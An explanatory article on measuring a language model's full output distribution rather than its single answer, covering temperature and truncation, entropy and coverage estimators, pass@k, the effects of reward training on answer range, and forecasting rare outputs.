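# Measuring a language model's output distribution rather than its single best answer

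## What an output distribution is and what a single answer hides

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which words are likely to follow others. It assigns a probability to every possible complete answer to a prompt, and the software around it usually uses these probabilities to draw one answer, called a sample, at random. The output distribution is the full list of these probabilities for one prompt, under stated settings for the draw. Measuring it means working out which other answers could have come up and how probable each was.

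Suppose a model answers "Paris" both to "What is the capital of France?" and to "Name a city". A grader can mark the first answer correct but cannot tell from it whether the model would answer "Paris" 99 times in 100 or 60 times in 100, which matters to anyone relying on the model. The second answer is even less informative, because thousands of other cities would have been equally acceptable. The model might name Paris 95% of the time, or it might name Paris 2% of the time and hundreds of other cities the rest of the time. A single answer does not show which is true or what other cities the model would name.

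Some questions fall in between. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of who was President of the United States in 2025. Joe Biden was President until January 20, and Donald Trump was President from then on. If a model always gives the same one of those names, its answer is incomplete, though not quite wrong.

Researchers who build benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have mostly graded single answers. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) examined 67 benchmark papers from COLM 2024 and ICLR 2025 and found that over 90% judged a model on a single or best generation. The count covers only two conferences, both held before the current models were released, but developers who get credit only for the likeliest answer still have little reason to attend to the others. *NoveltyBench* consists of prompts that different people would answer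 differently, such as "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die", "List a capital city in Africa" and "Tell me a riddle". It had a few forerunners, including a 2020 shared task named after the language-learning company Duolingo, in which systems had to produce several correct translations of one sentence.

Grading one answer is often reasonable, and more variation is not always better. Dhingra argues that the same variation counts as an error in one task and as the goal in another, so its value depends on the task, not the model. A single question can call for both consistency and variation. A model asked how to manage severe chronic pain should give the same verified facts and safe dosages every time, but the treatments it suggests should range widely.

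Expressing uncertainty, representing a population's opinions and generating creative ideas all depend directly on the distribution. A sentence reads the same whether the model would repeat it 99 times in 100 or 60, so stating uncertainty honestly requires more information than the sentence contains. A population's opinions form a distribution, and one answer can match only one of them. In creative work, a user who asks for another idea, or a thousand users who each ask once, will get whatever the rest of the distribution contains.

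### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. This is called autoregressive generation. The model uses the prompt to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then scores the whole vocabulary again based on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer.

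With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, softmax is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Softmax divides the logits by the temperature before exponentiating them, so higher temperatures shrink the gaps between logits. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 reduces the gap between neighboring logits from 1 to 0.5.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
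|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tokyo | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Lima | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Paris is about 2.7 times as probable as Tokyo at temperature 1 and about 1.6 times as probable at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of Paris approaches 1, and software handles a setting of zero by always picking the top token. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking, which is one reason a high temperature is a poor remedy for missing answers. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a temperature range of 0 to 2 and a second control, logit bias, which is added to a chosen token's logit before sampling. A bias of 1 on Tokyo would make it as probable as Paris.

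Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

At temperature 1, a top-k of 2, a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.2 each remove Lima from the table above and leave Paris at 0.73 and Tokyo at 0.27. If the software applies a temperature of 2 first, top-k still removes Lima, but top-p and min-p keep it. Top-p keeps it because Paris and Tokyo together no longer reach 0.9, and min-p keeps it because Lima's 0.19 is more than a fifth of Paris's 0.51. A token that truncation removes has a probability of exactly zero at that step, so taking more samples will never produce it there.

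The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 given token 1) × p(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The answer a model gives at temperature zero, which many benchmarks treat as its best, may not be its most probable one. Suppose the first token is "New" with probability 0.40, "Paris" with 0.35, and something else with 0.25. After "New" comes "York" with probability 0.5, "Delhi" with 0.3, or "Orleans" with 0.2. Then New York has probability 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, New Delhi has 0.12, and New Orleans has 0.08, while Paris has 0.35 if the answer ends there. At temperature zero the model still answers "New York", because it picks the most probable token at each step.

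The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A 200-token answer with a probability of 0.9 at each step has a total probability below one in a billion. Two samples of a short story will therefore almost never match word for word, and counting distinct texts would make every model look highly varied. A useful count has to group answers into equivalence classes, which are sets of answers that count as the same for the purpose at hand.

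### Base models and post-training

A model learns its probabilities in two broad phases of training with different aims. A base model has been through only the first, in which it learns to predict text. Each step of this training raises the probability of the token that came next in some document. If a phrase continues with "Paris" in 30% of its occurrences and with other cities in the rest, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30. The objective rewards matching these frequencies rather than being helpful, so a base model may well continue "Name a city" with "Name a river", as if it were completing a worksheet.

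Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards that a program can check. Training for reward changes the optimum, because a model gets the highest average reward by putting all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the second-best answer scores nearly as well. If ten answers tie for first place, the reward is the same whether the model uses all ten or only one. Developers commonly reduce this effect by adding a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In mode collapse, a model's samples concentrate on a few answers although many would be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which assistant models had lower-entropy distributions than earlier generations of models.

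### Entropy, breadth and calibration

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is. The surprise of an answer with probability p is −log p, which is small for likely answers and large for unlikely ones, and entropy is the average surprise over many draws:

H = −Σ p log p

The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. Suppose a model answers "Name a city" with Paris half the time, Tokyo a quarter of the time, and Lima and Cairo an eighth of the time each. The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and their average, weighted by probability, is 1.75 bits.

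Entropy is hard to interpret directly, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of answers, which is 2 raised to the entropy in bits or e raised to the entropy in nats. An entropy of 1.75 bits gives an effective number of about 3.4, so the model is as unpredictable as one that chooses evenly among 3.4 cities. If it had given each of the four cities a probability of one quarter, the effective number would be exactly 4. For the three-token table above, the effective number is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 2.8 at temperature 2.

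Entropy measures only spread, but people often use "diversity" loosely for several properties that don't always occur together. Breadth is how many meaningfully different answers a model gives with appreciable probability. A diversity score is any number that summarises how much a set of answers varies, and it can be high when breadth is low. For example, "Paris", "I'd go with Paris" and "How about the French capital?" share few words, so a score based on wording would be high even though all three answers name the same city.

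Calibration is agreement with a stated target. Suppose a model simulating a six-sided die returns a four half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. It has full breadth because it returns every face, but it is badly calibrated to a fair die, and its effective number of answers is about 4.5 rather than 6. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for France's capital has no breadth but is perfectly calibrated, because the target puts all the probability on that answer. Validity, the share of probability on acceptable answers, is separate from both breadth and calibration. For example, Lagos, Casablanca, Johannesburg and Mombasa are four different replies to "List a capital city in Africa", but none of them is a capital.

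A single answer can contain variety even when repeated answers are the same. If a model responds to every request for a good book with the same list of ten titles, the user gets a choice, but the output distribution contains only one answer. Dhingra calls variety within an answer intra-response pluralism and variety between answers inter-response diversity, and cites research in which current models tend to give consolidated answers that vary little from one sample to the next.

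### What the measurement depends on

A model has a separate output distribution for each combination of prompt, system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), temperature and truncation, so a result for one combination may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1, with web retrieval and tools turned off where possible. They regard this as the best case for diversity, since most providers' interfaces default to a lower temperature or to nucleus sampling. They also tried a system prompt that describes the model as "a producer of unique answers", and a procedure that asks for a different answer while the earlier ones stay in the conversation. Both methods change the text that the model reads, so they measure different distributions. In the second, the samples are also not independent, because the model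 generates each new answer with the earlier ones in view.

A provider can change the model behind a fixed name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the model behind "chat-latest" on October 7 and November 24, so samples collected under that name in September and December come from different distributions.

Models that reason before they answer add a complication. Such a model first writes a chain of reasoning, often long and often hidden from the user, and then a final answer that depends on it. The probability of a final answer is an average over all the chains that might have come first:

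P(answer) = Σ P(chain) × P(answer given chain)

Suppose that half of a model's reasoning chains settle on Lisbon, three in ten on Kyoto and two in ten on Nairobi. Over many runs, the model names a city other than Lisbon half the time, and the effective number is about 2.8. But once a chain has settled on Lisbon, the token "Lisbon" may have a probability of 0.99 in the final answer. That figure from a single run makes it look as if the model hardly ever names another city, because the randomness is in the reasoning that came before. The sum over all possible chains has far too many terms to compute, but running the model from the start many times and keeping only the final answers gives a proper sample from the distribution over answers.

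Which level to measure again depends on the purpose. Dhingra points out that differences in how programs are written are harmless as long as the programs all produce the same correct result.

### Three levels of access

How much of a distribution an outsider can measure depends on what the provider reveals. Anyone with the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, can compute every logit at every step, and from those the exact probability of any answer at any temperature, including answers that have never appeared in a sample. If the model reasons before it answers, this calculation gives an answer's exact probability only for a given chain of reasoning, and averaging over chains still requires sampling.

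With partial access, the provider returns log probabilities, or logprobs, for some tokens along with the text. A logprob of −0.105 corresponds to a probability of 0.90, and adding up the logprobs of an answer's tokens gives the logarithm of the answer's probability. According to OpenAI's reference page, users can request logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If the probabilities of those 20 add up to 0.97, the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.03 in unknown proportions. With text-only access, the researcher gets no probabilities and has to estimate them by drawing samples and counting.

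In late 2026 the leading closed models are mostly at the text-only level. OpenAI still documents logprobs, but GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, supports neither logprobs nor custom values for temperature and top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings whenever a model's reasoning is on. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but the guide's wording implies that GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still use the settings when it is off. The November 17 changelog entry for the newer GPT-6.2 models does not mention logprobs.

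Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that its interface for requests in OpenAI's format ignores the logprobs parameter and always returns the logprobs field empty. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1 and any top-p other than the default of 0.99, and the interface lowers any temperature above 1 to 1. Researchers can therefore measure the output distribution at only one setting, which excludes up to 1% of the probability at each step. Anthropic also keeps reasoning permanently on in Claude Fable 5.2.

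Google has also stopped returning logprobs for its Gemini 3 models, according to a reply on the company's forum. A developer, J_Kvt, had asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the absence was a bug, and the reply said it was intended. Google Cloud's migration guide for Gemini 4 tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests, and does not mention logprobs. xAI's *Chat Completions* says that Grok 4.20 and newer models silently ignore requests for logprobs, though the page still lists temperature and top-p.

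Researchers who want to read token probabilities therefore have to use models with public weights, older closed models, or the few current ones that can run without reasoning. They can only study the flagship models by sampling answers repeatedly, and even that has become more laborious. OpenAI's reference page lists a limit of 128 answers per request, but Anthropic's OpenAI-format interface returns only one, as does Gemini 4, according to Google's checklist. Collecting a hundred samples from either of those takes a hundred requests for every prompt.

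## How many samples are needed, and what a small sample misses

When a provider reveals only text, the researcher has to choose how many answers to draw per prompt. The right number depends mostly on the smallest probability that matters. If an answer has probability p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, ten draws will miss an answer that has a 10% probability about 35% of the time.

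| Probability of the answer | Chance that 10 draws miss it | Chance that 100 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

The last column is always close to 3/p. By the same arithmetic, if an answer never appears in n draws, its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. (The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996.) For ten draws, this approximation gives 30% and the exact calculation gives 26%, so ten samples without Lagos show only that the model names Lagos less than about a quarter of the time.

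The rule applies to a single answer that the researcher chose before sampling. It does not limit the combined probability of all the answers that didn't appear. If a model chose evenly among 1,000 cities, the cities missing from ten samples would have a combined probability of at least 99%, although each would have a probability of only 0.1%.

### Ten samples in five classes

Suppose ten requests to "Name a city" return Paris five times, Tokyo twice, and Lima, Cairo and Oslo once each. Even the estimate for Paris is rough, since five out of ten is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

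The simplest way to estimate the entropy is to put the observed shares into the formula as if they were the true probabilities. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.36 nats

The effective number is e to the power 1.36, or about 3.9 cities.

Entropy computed from sample frequencies is too low on average, partly because answers missing from the sample contribute nothing. Ten samples cannot give an effective number of answers above ten, even if the model chooses evenly among a thousand cities. Chance also tends to make a small sample more lopsided than the distribution it came from. With two equally likely answers and two draws, the draws agree half the time, giving an entropy of zero, and differ half the time, giving 0.69 nats. The average is 0.35 nats, half the true value.

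When the number of samples n is large compared with the number of classes K, the estimated entropy falls short of the true value by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats on average. For a prompt with 20 answers of nonzero probability, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 nats would take about 95 samples, and the effective number of answers would still be underestimated by roughly 10%. This calculation depends on K, which is not known in advance.

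### Estimating what the sample missed

A method from wartime code-breaking, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates how much probability belongs to classes that have not yet appeared. It needs only f₁, the number of classes seen exactly once:

estimated sample coverage = 1 − f₁/n

Lima, Cairo and Oslo each appeared once, so the coverage is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, and the model would name a new city on about 30% of further draws. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) explains the formula as a leave-one-out calculation. If we leave out each of the ten answers in turn, only these three cities are missing from the other nine answers, so three answers in ten would have been new.

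The estimate works for any distribution, but at ten samples it is very imprecise. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes prove that its mean squared error for n samples is at most 5/(n − 2), and they cite a sharper bound of 1/n by the statistician Herbert Robbins. At ten samples, even the sharper bound allows a typical error of 32 percentage points, which is more than the 30% being estimated. That limit falls to 10 points at 100 samples and 3 points at 1,000.

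Coverage also leads to an estimate of how many classes exist. With k classes seen, it is

k / coverage = kn / (n − f₁) = 5 × 10 / 7 ≈ 7.1

This step relies on the classes being about equally probable, because otherwise seeing 70% of the probability doesn't mean seeing 70% of the classes. In the example, an estimate of 7.1 implies that about two unseen cities share the remaining 30% of the probability, which would make each of them more likely than Lima appears to be. If each unseen city had a probability of 1% instead, there would be 30 of them and 35 cities in total. Classes that a sample misses tend to be rarer than the ones it includes, so 7.1 is better treated as a cautious minimum.

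Papers on language models do not always distinguish the share of possible categories that a sample contains from the share of probability those categories hold. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, define sample coverage as the share of categories but estimate it with the Good-Turing formula, which estimates the share of probability. The two can differ greatly. If a model says "Paris" 99% of the time and spreads the rest over a hundred other cities, a sample containing only "Paris" covers 99% of the probability but only one of the 101 categories.

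Entropy depends much less than the class count on how finely the unseen probability divides, because very rare classes add little to it. The Chao-Shen estimator, which the ecologists Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published in 2003, corrects the plug-in figure in two steps. It first multiplies every observed share by the coverage, so that Paris falls from 0.5 to 0.35, Tokyo from 0.2 to 0.14 and each singleton from 0.1 to 0.07. It then divides each class's contribution to the entropy by the chance that ten draws would have caught such a class at all:

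H = −Σ q ln q / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ), where q = coverage × observed share

A city with a probability of 0.07 has only a 52% chance of appearing in ten draws, so the correction counts each of the three singletons as nearly two cities. Paris would almost certainly have appeared, so its contribution barely changes. The contributions are 0.37 for Paris, 0.35 for Tokyo and 0.36 for each singleton. They add up to 1.81 nats, or an effective number of about 6.1. The correction raises the apparent breadth by more than half using the same ten draws.

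The formula breaks down at both extremes. If all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the entropy is undefined. If no class appears exactly once, the estimated coverage is 1 and the formula does not adjust for missing classes.

### How well the corrections work

McCabe and colleagues built a hybrid estimator to deal with these failures. It borrows a second method of counting classes, in which a language-inference model scores how strongly each pair of answers imply one another, and a matrix calculation turns the scores into a soft count. Ten answers with the same meaning give a soft count near 1, and ten unrelated answers give one near 10. The hybrid uses the larger of the soft count and the Good-Turing class estimate, or the soft count alone when every answer is different. It then replaces the coverage in the Chao-Shen formula with k divided by that number. If the soft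 count for the ten cities were 8, the coverage would fall from 0.7 to 0.625, but the entropy would rise only from 1.81 to 1.82.

They tested it on five models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters and on four sets of questions. Two had one correct answer per question, a third had biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers, and the fourth had questions such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven". For each question, they compared an estimate from ten samples with a reference value from 100.

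The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error for all 20 combinations of model and question set, between 31% and 64% below that of the plug-in estimate. The largest gains came where answers varied most. For the Mistral model on the biomedical questions, the error was 2.04 with the plug-in estimate, 1.31 with ordinary Chao-Shen and 0.73 with the hybrid. The hybrid's typical error there was still about 0.85 nats, enough to put the effective number off by a factor of more than two.

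The reference values are plug-in estimates too, so they are probably somewhat low. McCabe and colleagues defend them by showing that each further batch of ten samples added little information well before the hundredth sample. This is reassuring for short factual answers, which here ran to at most 100 tokens, but for a prompt with thousands of acceptable replies, new ones could still be appearing at that point. The correction can also overshoot. On three questions, the Gemma 3 model almost always gave one answer, but a very rare second answer appeared among the first ten samples, and the hybrid estimate was around ten times too high.

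*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), a newer paper by two of the same researchers, estimates the missing probability differently. If the class probabilities p were known, the average probability missed by n draws would be Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. The method starts with a trial value m for the missing probability, scales down the observed classes' probabilities to total 1 − m, and spreads m evenly over an estimated number of unseen classes. It then uses the formula to calculate the average probability that n draws from this distribution would miss, and adjusts m until the result equals m.

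For the ten cities, assuming five unseen classes gives a missing share of 0.30, which happens to match the Good-Turing estimate. Assuming two would give 0.20, and assuming twenty would give 0.56. Any answer about the unseen classes still depends on how many classes we assume there are.

McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on 72 artificial distributions with known entropy, using ten draws each time. With 20 to 50 equally likely classes, its typical error was 0.49 nats, compared with 0.73 for Chao-Shen and 1.39 for plug-in. SENECA had the smallest average error in all eight families of distribution when there were more classes than samples. With ten classes or fewer, an older estimator designed for small samples sometimes did better. SENECA's advantage also shrank on highly skewed distributions, where its error was 0.56 and Chao-Shen's was 0.57. Language models often produce skewed distributions,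 so using either correction will often matter more than which of the two is used.

### Forecasting answers that have not appeared

A bolder question is how many new answers further sampling would bring. The classical forecast, which I. J. Good and George Toulmin published in 1956, adds and subtracts the numbers of classes seen once, twice, three times and so on. If the researcher plans t times as many further draws as have already been made, the expected number of new classes is

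t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + t⁵ f₅ − …

In the city example, f₁ is 3, f₂ is 1 and f₅ is 1. For ten more draws (t = 1), the forecast is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 new cities, which is plausible. For twenty more draws (t = 2), it is 6 − 4 + 32 = 34 new cities, which is impossible. The 32 comes from Paris, which appeared five times. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes attribute this instability to weights that grow as powers of t, so a small change in the counts can greatly change the forecast.

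Smoothed versions multiply the later terms by factors that shrink toward zero. One common choice, cut off after six terms, brings the impossible 34 down to 3.4. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, built such an estimator into a procedure called KnowSum and applied it to nine models. To test diversity, they asked each model 1,000 times to name a possible application of language models and 1,000 times to invent a job it might find appealing, then grouped similar replies by their embeddings.

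Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 696 distinct applications and DeepSeek-V3 produced only 17. Li and colleagues estimated that a hundred times as many further queries would raise these totals to 3,013 and 48. For most models, the answers already seen made up about 23% of the estimated total.

The evidence for these totals is limited. When Li and colleagues tested the method, it accurately predicted the contents of hidden parts of their data, but the hidden part was never more than three times as large as the visible part, while the published totals extrapolate a hundredfold. The tests also used lists of theorems and diseases, for which the models had produced far more output than was available for these totals. The estimates imply that very different models had each produced almost the same fraction of their range, which is hard to believe, and some of that agreement may come from the estimator.

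Estimating how many distinct answers a model can give, including those not yet seen, can correct a misleading ranking. When asked repeatedly for theorems, GPT-3.5 named 868 valid ones and GPT-4o named 702. But a larger share of GPT-4o's theorems were rarely repeated, and its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 against 1,064. Each query asked for 20 theorems, though, and items in one list are not independent draws, because a model usually avoids repeating itself within a list.

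### Counting successes within a fixed number of attempts

Many practical questions need no forecast. A programmer who will look at five attempts wants to know the chance that at least one of them works, which researchers call pass@k, with k = 5 here. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. OpenAI researchers introduced this estimator in 2021 to grade computer code. With two correct answers among ten samples, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain neither, so pass@5 is 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives only 0.67, which is too low on average.

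Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, extend the formula to tasks with several useful outcomes. They apply it separately to each outcome and add up the results:

expected outcomes in k attempts = Σ [1 − C(n − nₜ, k) / C(n, k)]

Here nₜ is the number of samples that contain outcome t. For the ten sampled cities and k = 5, Paris contributes 0.996, Tokyo 0.778 and each city that appears once 0.5, so five draws would yield 3.27 distinct cities on average. If Oslo were an invalid answer, the total would be 2.77. Ecologists have long used the same calculation, called rarefaction, to compare sites where they caught different numbers of animals.

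Unlike the entropy estimates, this one is exactly right on average for any distribution, provided that the draws are independent and k is no larger than n. The average value of any estimate based on n draws is a polynomial in the class probabilities, of degree at most n. The expected number of classes in k draws is a polynomial of degree k, so an unbiased estimate exists. Entropy contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial, so no formula can estimate it without bias for every distribution. A researcher interested in a particular number of attempts is therefore better off reporting the expected number of classes than an entropy.

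Le Bronnec and Yokota tested four open-weight models on five tasks that programs can check, including designing molecules and repairing security flaws in software. Each task has its own rule for what counts as a new outcome. For example, two molecules with the same core structure count as one outcome, as do two repairs that modify the same functions. The researchers varied the temperature and turned reasoning on or off, which made 24 configurations in all.

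In four of the five tasks, the configuration that did best on a single attempt was not the one with the best coverage over the full budget of 5 to 20 attempts. On software repair, the five best configurations by single-attempt quality included none of the five best by coverage, and they fell 25% short of the best coverage on average. Choosing configurations by the surface variety of their outputs did equally badly on that task. Across all five tasks, the average shortfall was 12.1% when choosing by quality and 11.0% when choosing by surface variety.

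Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons. Single-attempt quality fell in 25 of those 38, but the gain from more varied attempts usually outweighed the loss from worse ones. Showing the model its earlier attempts and asking for something different was less dependable. It helped all eight configurations tested on evidence search and hurt all eight on software repair. These chained attempts are not independent, so the formula does not apply to them. Le Bronnec and Yokota instead scored the attempts in each chain in the order the model produced them.

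All of these scores depend on the rule for counting outcomes. Two repairs that change the same function in quite different ways count as one outcome, and a sensible diagnosis that is missing from the reference list is not counted.

### Base models and reward-trained models at large k

The most disputed use of pass@k is to measure how post-training changes a model's range. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on checkable rewards, mostly in mathematics but also in programming and visual reasoning. The starting models were base models, except in programming and visual reasoning, where they had already had some post-training. The reward-trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics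 benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average success on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With k = 128 attempts, the base model solves the easy problem almost surely and the hard one 92% of the time, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages only 56%. The trained model's loss on the hard problem outweighs its gain on the easy one only when k is large.

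A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On a much harder competition, they found one for five out of six problems, a very small sample. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program must pass a full set of tests and is nearly impossible to guess.

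Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised the whole curve above the base model's. They concluded that current reward training helps a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones.

Later work supports the finding that the two curves cross more than it supports the conclusion drawn from it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 512 samples from a 4-billion-parameter base model and from its reward-trained version on each of 120 competition problems. The trained model solved 19.8% of problems on one attempt and the base model 10.3%, but at k = 256 they were nearly equal, at 61.4% and 61.6%. The researchers then generated text with the base model, but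 used the trained model's choice at the roughly 4% of tokens where the two models' top choices differed. This hybrid almost matched the trained model on one attempt and reached 67.5% at k = 256.

The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result suggests that the trained model could keep much of what it gained in training while giving a wider range of answers. It cannot show that training created new solutions, because the hybrid uses both models at every step.

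*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) follows problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. It reports that a fair number became solvable during training, although the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems. Some of the newly solved problems may have been solvable before training, because zero successes in 256 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of producing no correct answers in one set of 256 attempts and a 40% chance of producing at least one in the next, even with no training in between. A second experiment in the paper provides stronger evidence. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

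*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training might rarely achieve this. Reward training uses the model's own samples, so if none of the samples for a problem are correct, there is nothing to reinforce. With eight attempts per problem, a solution that has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt never appears 92% of the time. The paper argues that training needs some outside structure, such as a planned sequence of problems, before rewards can improve the model on the hardest ones.

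The claim that reward training never enables a model to solve new problems now looks too strong, but several experiments have found that it makes models lose rare solutions. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters and Zhang and colleagues' had 8 billion, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown. Both teams also sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and the top-p cutoff made some answers impossible to sample at any k.

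### Outputs too rare to sample

Some outputs matter even when they are too rare to detect with a sample of ordinary size. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests, half a million test requests will more often than not produce none. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million test requests with no dangerous instructions in the responses.

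In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probability that a randomly drawn input would make a given unlikely token the model's top choice. They used very small models whose weights they could inspect. Their more successful approach, importance sampling, oversamples inputs likely to produce the token and gives each success less weight to compensate. If it draws an input a thousand times as often as normal, a success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. The other approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the probability from its tail.

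Importance sampling and extrapolating from a fitted curve both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling gives too low an estimate if the search misses a whole family of inputs that cause the output, and extrapolation fails if the curve has the wrong shape far from the data. Both methods also require the exact distribution of inputs, which nobody has for the public's requests to a chatbot.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, estimates the probability that each of many test requests will produce a specified bad output, then measures how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, implies that under broad conditions such maxima follow a regular pattern. In the paper's version, if p is the highest probability,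 −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose the surprise, meaning the negative natural log of the bad output's probability, is 20 for the worst of 100 requests and 16 for the worst of 1,000. A surprise of 16 is a probability of about one in nine million. The tenfold increase in requests multiplied the surprise by 0.8. If the next three tenfold increases do the same, the surprise falls to 8.2, so the worst of a million requests should produce the bad output about once in 3,600 tries.

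Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could remain accurate over up to a thousandfold increase in requests. The forecasts assume that real users send the same kinds of request as the testers and that the pattern continues beyond the data. A user who keeps rewording a request until it works violates the first assumption. The method also needs very small probabilities for individual requests, which are easy to compute from token probabilities but take a very large number of samples to estimate by counting.

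## Deciding when two answers count as different

Every count so far has assumed that someone had already sorted the answers into classes. That is easy for cities and much harder for stories. Suppose a user asks a model three times for a short story about a lighthouse and gets these plots:

- Marta, a lighthouse keeper, finds a letter in a bottle and rows out to return it to the sailor who wrote it. He turns out to be her lost brother.
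- An old man called Jonas, who tends a lamp on the coast, picks up a message that has washed ashore. He takes it by boat to its author and discovers his missing brother.
- Marta, a lighthouse keeper, finds a letter in a bottle and burns it unread. The next night, the lamp will not light.

The model has given three answers if different wording is enough, but only two if the plot has to differ, because Jonas's story is Marta's first story with new names. Under a third possible rule, an answer counts only if it is useful to a user who has seen the others. A parent who wants any bedtime story with a lighthouse would be happy with whichever came first and so would count one answer, while a screenwriter collecting plots would count two.

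### Counting words

The simplest measures look only at wording. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of such sequences. The same ratio appears in research on children's language from the 1940s and 1950s, according to Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, who call it Unique-n. Take three suggestions for a Mother's Day gift:

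- A: Buy your mother some flowers
- B: Buy your mother some chocolates
- C: Get mom a nice bouquet

A and B contain ten words in total, six of them distinct, so distinct-1 is 0.6. Five of their eight two-word sequences are distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.63. A and C have no words in common and score 1 on both measures, the highest possible value, although both suggest flowers.

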